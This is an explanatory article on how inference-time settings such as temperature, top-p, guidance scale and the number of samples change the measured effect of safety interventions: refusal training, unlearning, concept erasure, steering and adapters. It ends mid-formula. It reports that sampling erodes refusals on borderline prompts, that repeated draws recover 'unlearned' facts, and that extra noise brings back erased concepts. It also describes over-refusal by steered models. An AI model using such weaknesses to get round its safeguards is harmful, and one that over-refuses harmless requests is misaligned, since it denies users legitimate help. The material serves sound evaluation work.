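# How inference-time settings change the measured effect of AI safety interventions

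## Safety interventions and the settings that act on them

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to a generative AI model, or to the process that runs it, so that it produces less harmful output. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and editing an image generator to stop it drawing a certain subject. Researchers usually measure the effect in one configuration, but the people who later run the model can often choose a different one. The *deployer* is whoever runs the model for users: the developer, a customer using the developer's programming interface (API), or someone hosting a model whose weights are public. A *setting* is any value that the deployer chooses when running the model, without retraining it, and an *operating point* is one full combination of settings.

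### How the models produce output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate stage, with its own settings, then picks a token from those probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into segments, one per token, each as long as its token is probable. Greedy decoding skips the random draw and always picks the most probable token. Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely, while a high one evens out the probabilities. Top-k limits the draw to a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p limits it to the most probable tokens up to a total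 probability of p. The chosen token is added to the text before the network scores the next one, so one unlikely draw early on can change the whole response. Temperature alone never removes a token, however improbable, so a harmful continuation that training has made very unlikely is still possible, and its probability depends partly on the settings.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. During training, developers add more and more noise to real images, and the network learns to reverse the process. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, removes noise from a compressed representation, which a decoder turns into a picture at the end. The prompt acts at every step through the guidance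 scale, which multiplies the difference between the network's noise estimate with the prompt and its estimate without it (*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced this technique in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* and found that it reduces variety among the images but improves the quality of each one, much as a low temperature does in other generators.

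### The interventions

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional form at OpenAI, in which the model learns either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seems to intend. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with a scheme that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a careful general answer can score higher than a flat refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared training on example answers, training on examples that include reasoning about safety, and preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. It found that the training method changed how the models computed a refusal internally. Two models that refuse equally often in a test may therefore respond differently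 when a setting changes.

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular data, facts or abilities from a trained model while preserving the rest. The strictest standard requires the result to be statistically identical to a model retrained without the unwanted data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes removal from behavioural suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the underlying knowledge recoverable, and notes that a refusal does not show that the knowledge is gone. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

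Concept erasure is the counterpart for image generators. It edits the model so that it stops producing a particular concept, such as one painter's style. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that steer generation away from the concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it, and tests whether erased concepts come back. With a method called ESD-x, an automatic classifier recognised the erased concept in 3.6% of images made from ordinary prompts, but in 30.7% when the researchers added extra noise during generation and kept the best match from several runs. With gradient ascent, a more destructive method, the rate rose only from 0.6% to 2.7%. However, gradient ascent did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52% of images, compared with 71% for ESD-x.

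*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced safety guidance, which adds a term to each denoising step to push the image away from a list of inappropriate concepts, without changing the model's weights. The term acts only on the parts of the noise estimate that would move the image towards those concepts, and it has its own scale.

Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. The simplest version multiplies a fixed direction by a steering strength and adds the result to the activations. A common choice of direction is the "refusal direction", the average difference between the activations on harmful prompts that the model refuses and those on harmless prompts that it answers. More selective versions include *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which edits an activation only when it matches a pattern associated with harmful responses.

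A safety adapter is a small set of extra weights that is trained while the main model stays frozen, then multiplied by a scale and added to the model. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained one adapter on synthetic documents built around the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, and another on similar documents without values content. Their intervention was the difference between the two adapters.

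### Strength settings and generation settings

Safety guidance, activation steering and safety adapters each have a *strength setting*, a number that scales the intervention. A *generation setting*, such as temperature, top-p, the prompt guidance scale or numerical precision, belongs to the underlying generator and exists whether or not anyone has intervened. The two kinds of setting can't be distinguished by their arithmetic alone. For example, the prompt guidance scale, a generation setting, enters the same denoising step in much the same way as the safety guidance scale, a strength setting.

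Refusal training, unlearning and concept erasure change a model's weights before deployment. The deployer normally has no setting to adjust the strength of these interventions, but generation settings still affect them.

Interventions with a strength setting also require someone to choose its value. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters have a natural strength of 1, the scale at which they were trained. Steering along the refusal direction has no natural strength, so Lowet and Kurzeja had to search for a good value, which was 0.3 on their main test model. A published result for a steering method therefore reflects a strength that someone chose, often by considering both safety and usefulness. Whether deployers can change that strength depends on how they access the model, since someone hosting open weights controls far more than an API customer.

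### The safety gain

To say what an intervention achieves, one needs to know what would have happened without it. The *matched control* is the same model without the intervention, tested with all other settings equal. Write k for the operating point, H0(k) for the harm rate of the matched control and H1(k) for the harm rate with the intervention. The *safety gain* is then

G(k) = H0(k) − H1(k).

On one of Garg and colleagues' two prompt sets, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 87.3% of the time without steering and 30.6% of the time with their method, a drop of 56.7 percentage points at the operating point they tested.

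A fair comparison between models requires the same inference settings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw a parallel with clinical trials, where nobody would accept a new treatment as better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. Comparing a safety-trained model at temperature 0 with its untrained counterpart at temperature 1 would be the same mistake. Other differences between the models can also distort the comparison. To compare two styles of safety training, Yuan and colleagues built a pair of models with the same architecture, data and amount of safety training. They also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5, but acknowledged that this comparison was less clean because those models differ in many other ways.

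The gain is a difference, so it can shrink for two unrelated reasons. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Operating point | H0, control | H1, with intervention | Gain G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the developer tested | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| B | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| C | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| D | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

At B the intervention has failed in part, so some harmful output that it used to prevent now gets through. At C it works as well as before, but the untreated model has become less able to do harm, perhaps because a high temperature is garbling its answers, so there is less to prevent. Someone who saw only the last column couldn't tell B from C. At D the gain is the same as at A, but users meet three times as much harmful output. Reports of G therefore need to include H0 and H1.

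A strength setting can change only H1, because the control has no intervention to scale. At strength zero, the gain is zero by construction. A generation setting acts on both models, so it can change both rates.

Both movements occur in real tests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests models trained with its safety method, PreSafe, under different sampling settings. H1 rose with temperature as more attacks succeeded, and on one set of difficult attacks the success rate climbed sharply above a temperature of 0.8. The gain could have fallen by less than H1 rose if the untreated models also became more harmful at those temperatures.

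*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) tests models as their developers released them, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Most became easier to attack as the temperature rose, but attack success on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 peaked at 0.5 and partly fell back at 1. The paper attributes this drop to noise making the model worse at following instructions. If a model like that were the control, H0 would fall between 0.5 and 1, and the gain could shrink without any fault in the intervention.

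### Attack success and over-refusal

For language models, the usual harm rate is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests or attacks that obtain a harmful output. This definition does not specify how many responses to sample per request, so that number is part of the operating point. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss one study that counted a request as a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, and compared the result with that of a method that got only one response per request.

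A model that refuses everything has a low attack success rate, and a model that outputs nonsense may have one too. Measuring *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, exposes the first case. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a request from a standard test set: "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" They argue that safety and over-refusal should always be evaluated together, and find that few papers on defences do so thoroughly.

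Garg and colleagues' results show how much the second measure can change the assessment of an intervention. Adding the refusal direction on Qwen3-8B cut attack success to zero, compared with 30.6% for their own selective method. But on prompts that the unsteered model had already answered safely, the refusal direction raised refusals from 24.9% to 96.5%, while the selective method raised them from 24.8% to 25.4%. (Some of those prompts were harmful and the model had rightly refused them, so the change is more informative than the level.) Most interventions fall somewhere between these extremes. At their normal strength, Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. Varying the adapters' strength traced a *frontier*, a curve of safety against usefulness on which a single test result is one point.

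Over-refusal tests do not detect gibberish, because a gibberish reply to a harmless question is not a refusal. Detecting it requires checking the text itself. Garg and colleagues set limits in advance on repetition, on how improbable the steered text was under the model, and on other measures. The steering strengths they selected met all the limits in three of six combinations of model and prompt set and missed one limit in each of the others. Lowet and Kurzeja instead tested abilities and found that general knowledge and mathematics held up, while coding and tool use got somewhat worse.

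Nonsense can also push the measured harm rate up. The judge that decides whether an output is harmful is usually another model, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which one marked responses as harmful although they contained nothing except placeholder or end-of-text markers. If a is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a),

where TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. In their worked example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, because the errors fall differently. If those two systems were a control and a treated model, the test would show a gain of 14 points where there was none. Equal error rates on both sides do less harm: the measured gain is then the true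 one multiplied by TPR − FPR, which shrinks it but cannot create it. There is reason to worry about the unequal case. Beyer and colleagues cite evidence that judges raise more false alarms on models with "circuit breakers", a training-based defence, than on the baseline models. A setting that changes the style of the output could shift a judge's errors in the same way.

Each of these measurements uses particular settings. Beyer and colleagues report that tests of language models' resistance to attack mostly use greedy decoding, although chatbots in use generally sample their answers. They also ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways that a careful researcher might have chosen, varying the prompt template, the numerical precision and the filter on the attack's tokens. With a system prompt in place, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. This range describes one model's harm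 rate. For interventions, the important questions are how much G(k) changes with k, and what a developer who measured it at one k can claim when someone else chooses a different k.

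## Temperature and top-p in models trained to refuse

Refusal training has no strength setting, but temperature and top-p can change how often a trained model refuses, because the model samples a refusal token by token, like any other text.

### From scores to probabilities

Write z(i) for the score that the network gives token i. At temperature T, the softmax function gives that token the probability

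p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned in training. A smaller T stretches the gaps between scores and a larger one shrinks them. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as a request for greedy decoding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

Most default temperatures fall in a narrow range. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a program for running open models) and 1.0 for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Deployers may use higher temperatures when they want more varied text, for example in creative writing.

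Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, whereas top-k keeps a fixed number. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which a top-p of 0.75 leaves four candidates for the next word: three English words and the Chinese word for "fox". The Chinese word has a 16% chance of being selected, but at a top-p of 0.7 it is excluded. Unlike temperature, top-p can remove a token altogether, and a small change in p can be enough to do so.

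The order of temperature and top-p also matters. Top-p selects tokens by their cumulative probability, which temperature changes, so it may keep different tokens if it runs before temperature scaling rather than after. Top-k keeps the same tokens at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change their ranking. By default, llama.cpp applies top-p first.

### A model with two options

Suppose that a model can begin its response in only two ways, "refuse" and "comply". Let g be the score of "refuse" minus the score of "comply". Softmax then simplifies to

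P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(g/T)).

Under greedy decoding, the model refuses whenever g is positive, however small. Suppose 90% of a set of harmful prompts have g = 4, so the model leans strongly towards refusing, and 10% have g = −1, so it leans slightly towards complying. The last column of the table gives the share of prompts that would get both refusals and compliance in five draws.

| Temperature | Compliance, g = 4 | Compliance, g = −1 | Average compliance | Mixed results in five draws |
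|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 88% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 73% | 8.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 62% | 17.0% | 51.3% |

As temperature increases, average compliance first falls and then rises. A little randomness leads the model to refuse some prompts it would otherwise have answered, while it still rarely complies with the prompts it strongly refuses. Average compliance is lowest, at about 8.3%, near T = 0.75. Above that temperature, increased compliance with the strongly refused prompts, which are the larger group, outweighs the added refusals.

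Between T = 0.5 and T = 1, the average attack success rate barely changes, but the share of prompts that get both refusals and compliance more than triples. The average barely changes because new refusals on some prompts offset new compliance on others. A stable attack success rate is therefore poor evidence that the model responds consistently to each prompt.

If the sampler also applies top-p = 0.9 after temperature, the failure rate on the first kind of prompt at T = 1 falls from 1.8% to zero. "Refuse" has a probability of 98.2%, which meets the threshold alone, so the sampler drops "comply". At T = 2, "refuse" has a probability of only 88.1%, so the sampler keeps "comply" at its full 11.9%. As temperature rises, the compliance rate jumps from zero to 10% at about T = 1.82.

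If the software applies top-p before temperature, it uses the T = 1 probabilities and removes "comply" before a higher temperature can raise its probability. The same settings, T = 2 and top-p = 0.9, then give 0% compliance, compared with 11.9% in software that applies temperature first. La Rosa found that reversing the order changed accuracy on test questions by at most four points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1, so the effect may be small at ordinary settings.

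Top-p also raises the probability of whichever option is already more likely, including compliance. On the second kind of prompt at T = 0.4, the model would comply 92% of the time without top-p and 100% with it.

A real refusal spans several tokens and can be worded in many ways. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals Qwen2.5-7B gave to one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of samples on refused prompts departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those samples still refused in different words, so a departure from the greedy opening does not necessarily mean the model complied.

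### How often decisions change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured the equivalent of the table's last column in real models. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets, with no added attack text. Each model answered each prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature, for 20 configurations per model and 70,080 responses in all. Top-p and top-k were off. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

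Larsen's stability index for a prompt is the share of its responses that have the most common label. If 11 of 20 responses are partial, seven comply and two refuse, the index is 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, and counts a "flip" if its responses don't all have the same label.

Across all 20 configurations, 18% to 28% of prompts flipped, depending on the model. The next table gives the flip rates across the five seeds at each temperature.

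| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average index fell much less, from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1, because most prompts kept the same label throughout. Many flips were also only between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate across the 20 configurations fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The lower figure is more relevant to an attack success rate that counts only full compliance.

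Full compliance was nevertheless lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that high temperatures may have produced less coherent responses that failed to engage with the request. La Rosa tested thirteen models, including these four, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and only Llama 3.1 8B had already lost accuracy at T = 1. This makes Larsen's explanation more plausible for Llama than for the other three. Sampling could also have lowered full compliance without making responses incoherent, because, as in the two-option example, it makes a model refuse some requests that it would have answered under greedy decoding. Some responses may also have shifted from full to partial compliance. Larsen's figures do not distinguish between these possibilities.

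#### Flips that the model did not cause

At T = 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts flipped across five responses, even though greedy decoding should give the same response each time. Rounding in the hardware is part of the cause. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny difference in the order of the additions can put "butter" ahead, which changes the rest of the text. In Larsen's tests, Llama gave identical text for all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts, compared with 17.6% for Qwen 2.5.

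The judge also ran at a temperature above zero and added noise of its own. Among prompts where all five greedy responses were identical, it gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 therefore came from the judge alone, and the number could be higher because this check covers only prompts with identical responses. Judge noise is unlikely to explain the rise in Llama's flip rate from 5.1% to 23.6%, since the judge gave different labels to only 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses. For Qwen 2.5 the figure was 3.61%, so its flip rates deserve more caution.

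Larsen also had a second judge label the responses of Llama and Qwen 2.5. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels. Using only the responses they agreed on cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. That restriction removes some real variation as well as some errors, since judges are most likely to disagree on borderline responses.

#### How many samples a test needs

Larsen then checked, for Llama 3.1 8B only, how often a small number of samples would give the same verdict on a prompt as the majority of all five.

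| Temperature | Agreement with one sample | Agreement with three samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends one sample at T = 0, three at 0.3 and all five at 0.7 or 1. For samples drawn from a mixture of temperatures, Larsen recommends ten. Five samples match their own majority by construction, so the study shows that three are too few to pass 97% at the higher temperatures, but not that five are enough. A majority verdict also hides rare failures, because a prompt that obtains one harmful answer in five still counts as refused. Such hidden failures become more likely with more draws per prompt.

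### Refusals at high temperatures

Larsen's sweep stopped at T = 1, but Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models up to T = 2. They ran 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts under greedy decoding and selected those that each model refused, which are close to the first kind of prompt in the two-option example. They drew ten samples per selected prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and counted a refusal as preserved only if the sampled response was a coherent refusal.

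At T = 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. Results for individual models and prompt sets ranged from 84.0% to 97.9%. Incoherent responses counted as lost refusals, so the losses overstate how often the models complied.

On one of the three prompt sets, Qwen3.8-27B preserved 97.1%, 95.7% and 87.1% of its refusals at the three temperatures, roughly the 98.2%, 93.5% and 88.1% that g = 4 predicts. Some prompts must have had a smaller g, however, because the model also ran with a top-p of 0.95, which would have removed "comply" completely at T = 1 if every prompt had g = 4.

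High temperatures were much less likely to produce harmful responses to prompts that a model had answered harmlessly, rather than refused, under greedy decoding. At T = 2, between 0.7% and 1.4% of samples for these prompts were harmful. The main risk was that a model would fail to refuse prompts it would otherwise have refused.

Howard and colleagues also tested a remedy that first decodes a few tokens greedily. If these match the opening of a known refusal, the system continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards them and samples at the chosen temperature. The method raised the preserved share at T = 2 from 91.9% to 98.3% and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time for requests that the model did not refuse. It can't help where greedy decoding itself complies. In the two-option example, a perfect version would remove every failure on the first kind of prompt and have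 no effect on the second kind, so average compliance would be 7.3% at T = 1 and 6.2% at T = 2.

#### Separating compliance from collapse

At high enough temperatures, many models stop producing sensible text. La Rosa found that six of thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice questions when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. Accuracy fell because the models ran on to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they chose more wrong answers. Top-p and similar methods recovered most of the lost accuracy, but made almost no difference for models that had not lost any.

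Top-p does not always prevent the collapse. When the probabilities are nearly even, the smallest set of tokens that adds up to the top-p threshold may contain many poor ones. Howard and colleagues first tried Llama 3.1 8B with its default top-p of 0.9. Their detector flagged 70.5% of responses as degenerate at T = 1.5 and nearly all at T = 2, so they switched that model to a different sampling method.

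Some evaluations count an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases, so they can count gibberish as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 harmful requests and 100 attempts at each, at an ordinary sampling temperature. Phrase matching found at least one success for every request, but reading the responses found one for only about 42% of requests. One person did that reading informally, though the gap is large enough to matter. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that phrase matching agreed with human labels on 70.2% of 272 responses, compared with 88.2% for Llama-Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text.

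### Average harm rates at different temperatures

Jiang and colleagues drew five responses per prompt from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. For R1-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, the share of prompts for which all five responses were safe fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-p or top-k had little effect.

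The all-five measure can fall even when average safety stays the same, because a single unsafe response is enough to fail a prompt. So this fall does not mean that R1-7B's average safety dropped by a third. In the two-option example, the share of prompts refused in all five draws falls from 89.8% at T = 0.5 to 82.2% at T = 1, while average refusal stays at about 91%. Jiang and colleagues' main results for R1-7B on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, show the same gap between the all-five measure and the average. Under greedy decoding, 36.4% of responses were safe. At T = 0.6, on a smaller subset of the prompts, 35.3% were safe on average, but all five were safe for only 15.0% of prompts.

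R1-7B had not yet received the safety training that Jiang and colleagues later proposed, so it resembles a control more than a treated model. The PreSafe paper varied the temperature for R1-7B and the related R1-8B after safety training. Attack success still rose with temperature, most clearly on the harder of the two prompt sets, while top-p and top-k had milder effects.

Safety therefore worsened with temperature both before and after training. The two sets of results can't be subtracted from each other, because the two studies used different judges and different measures. The PreSafe sweep also used a different judge from the paper's main results, and the two judges differed by around 10%. The main results were all measured at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. At those settings, training cut attack success on R1-7B from 64.4% to 18.8% on the harder prompts, a drop of 45.6 points.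 It is unknown how much of that drop would remain at a temperature of 1.

*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* found much smaller changes when it tested nine models on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. Attack success on Qwen2.5-32B rose from 87.4% at T = 0 to 89.8% at 0.5 and 90.1% at 1. This rise of 2.7 points is small, although the paper describes the model as markedly fragile to temperature. Treating the prompts at each temperature as independent samples gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference. Four of the other models changed by less than one point, well within that error.

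The test left little room for attack success to rise with temperature. Its system prompt cast the model as a former rogue trader who explains financial crimes without moral judgement, and seven of the nine models gave harmful answers to more than three-quarters of the prompts even under greedy decoding. When most answers are already harmful, temperature can also turn compliance into refusal. Attack success on Qwen3-8B fell from 86.7% to 84.2% between T = 0 and T = 1. The paper suggests that noise disrupts a smaller model's coherence, but a shift of weakly held compliance towards refusal would have the same effect. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations or show how many prompts changed in either direction.

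### Why borderline prompts are more exposed

Greedy decoding depends on the sign of g but not on its size. A developer who tests refusal training at T = 0 therefore scores a prompt that the model now barely refuses the same as one it refuses by a wide margin, whereas sampling would show the difference.

Suppose an untrained model has g = −4 on every harmful prompt. It complies 100% of the time under greedy decoding, 98.2% at T = 1 and 88.1% at T = 2. Training then raises g by different amounts on different prompts. The table gives the resulting safety gain, in percentage points.

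| g after training | Gain at T = 0 | Gain at T = 1 | Gain at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 98.2 | 86.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 96.4 | 76.2 |
| 1 | 100 | 71.3 | 50.3 |
| −1 | 0 | 25.1 | 25.8 |

The first three rows look identical in a greedy test. At T = 1, the gain on the borderline prompt (g = 1) falls by more than a quarter, while the other two barely change. In the last row, training made compliance less likely but not enough to change the greedy choice, so a greedy test does not detect the improvement.

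Refusal training probably leaves many prompts near the boundary, because people disagree about what a model should refuse. Larsen used keywords to sort the prompts by topic. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 112 prompts related to copyright had an average stability index of 0.568, and 89.3% were unstable. The 15 prompts about self-harm had an average of 0.990, and none was unstable. Of the hacking prompts, 22% were unstable. Much of the instability therefore came from requests such as reproducing a copyrighted passage, where it is unclear whether an answer would be harmful. This makes the overall flip rate less alarming, but it supports the idea that sampling affects decisions near the boundary most.

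Larsen also found that, within each model, the prompts it complied with more often were less stable. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a prompt that the model always refuses has a stability index of 1. Among prompts that it mostly refuses, any rise in compliance is therefore likely to lower the index.

Larsen and Howard and colleagues tested models that had already received refusal training and did not compare them with versions that lacked it, so their results don't measure the safety gain directly. They show how sampling affects H1, the harm rate with the intervention, but not H0, the harm rate of the matched control, which might respond quite differently. La Rosa compared Llama 3.1 8B with Hermes-3, which other developers trained from the same base model, and found that Hermes-3 lost 19 points of accuracy between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3 while Llama lost 38. If refusal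 training also changes how sensitive a model is to temperature, the treated model and its control could start producing gibberish at different temperatures, which would change the measured gain for a reason unrelated to refusal.

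## Repeated sampling and knowledge that unlearning should have removed

Temperature and top-p affect the chance that a single response is harmful, and the number of responses, or draws, affects the chance that at least one is. The number of draws is also a setting, because a deployer decides how many candidate answers the system generates for each request and how many times a user can ask for another. Someone who hosts an open-weight model can take as many draws as their computing budget allows. The number of draws matters especially for unlearning, because one response that contains a password or a private fact can be enough to expose what unlearning was meant to remove.

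### The arithmetic of repeated draws

Call a response a leak if it reveals information that the model should have forgotten. If each draw leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in k draws is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A leak rate of 1% per draw therefore becomes 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% over 100 draws.

| Leak rate per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
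| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula applies to one prompt. For a set of prompts, the share that leak after many draws depends on how leaks are distributed across prompts as well as on the average leak rate. Suppose model A leaks on 1% of draws for every prompt, while model B always leaks on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Both leak on 1% of single draws. After 100 draws per prompt, A has leaked on about 63% of the prompts and B on 1%. A greedy test would show no leaks in A and leaks on 1% of prompts in B, so it would wrongly rank A as the safer model under repeated sampling.

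### What unlearning training changes

Most unlearning methods start from questions paired with the answers that the model should forget. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It minimises log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Nothing in this objective says when to stop, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, show a model that collapsed into repeating the word "always". GradDiff adds ordinary training on data that the model should keep. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) instead minimises

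(2/β) log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β),

where π₀ is the probability before unlearning and β controls how smooth the loss is. The loss flattens as the ratio approaches zero, so answers that have already become unlikely get less weight. RMU works on the model's activations, pushing those for unwanted text towards a random direction.

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of one wording of the answer. Because probabilities sum to one, the lost probability moves to other responses. Li and colleagues argue that most of it goes to responses that were already likely, including paraphrases of the same answer, and call this the squeezing effect. In their example from TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, Llama 3.2 1B answered before unlearning that one author typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered that she mainly writes in English. A standard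 measure of word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20, although the model had kept the fact. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), gradient ascent also moves probability from other unlikely outputs to the most likely one.

Greedy decoding reveals a leak when the most likely output is a paraphrase. Li and colleagues used it to test for this kind of failure and consider it stricter than sampling. But when the most likely output is a wrong answer, greedy decoding misses any probability that remains on the correct one. In the earlier two-option example, let g now be the wrong answer's score minus the correct answer's. If unlearning raises g from −4 to 2, the model goes from always leaking to never leaking under greedy decoding. At T = 1, it still leaks on 12% of single draws and has a 72% chance of leaking at least once in ten draws.

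A leak may depend on a single unlikely token near the start. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 responses from an unlearned model to a question about the price of a driving test (£45.50). After the pound sign, the digit 4 had an average probability of 18%. Once the model had generated the 4, the probabilities of later tokens rose to 64% and then 86%. These averages come from only two leaking responses, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

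### What a clean test can rule out

A finite number of clean answers can't prove that the leak probability p is zero, but it limits how large p can plausibly be. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) introduced a formal framework for calculating this limit. An evaluator samples n answers to a question, scores each one for leakage and calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next answer leaks.

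For a yes-or-no score, Scholten and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound. If S of n draws leak, the bound at confidence 1 − α is the 1 − α quantile of the beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and n − S. In other words, it is the value of p at which S or fewer leaks would occur with probability α. With no leaks, that condition is (1 − p)^n = α, which gives

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

If 100 draws produce no leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is 2.95% at 95% confidence. The bound falls to 0.99% if 300 draws produce no leak, and rises to 4.7% if one of 100 draws leaks.

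A test with no leaks is weak evidence that an equal number of future draws will also be clean. After 100 clean draws, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate is 2.95%, and at that rate the next 100 draws would produce at least one leak 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a leak over k draws is at most 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 times k clean draws, or roughly 5,800 for k = 100, for a single question at a single operating point. Testing more questions or operating points also creates more bounds that can be wrong. Among 400 bounds at 95% confidence, up to 20 would on average be too low.

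Scores that count partial leaks need a looser bound. Scholten and colleagues take the observed share of responses that score above a chosen leakage threshold and add √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), this margin is 12 percentage points for n = 100 sampled responses and 3.8 points for n = 1,024.

They applied the yes-or-no bound to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone, but with sampling, the bound on the leak rate exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. The actual rates were probably lower, because the bound includes a margin for sampling error. On TOFU, some pairs of unlearning methods had the same greedy score on a question but clearly different distributions over 1,024 sampled responses.

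### How leakage grows with the number of draws

Reisizadeh and colleagues measured this growth directly. Their metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing response among k draws, averaged over the questions. With a yes-or-no score it is the chance of at least one leak. Drawing only k responses per question would give a noisy estimate, so they drew 200 and averaged over every possible subset of size k. If c of n responses leak, the estimate is

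1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

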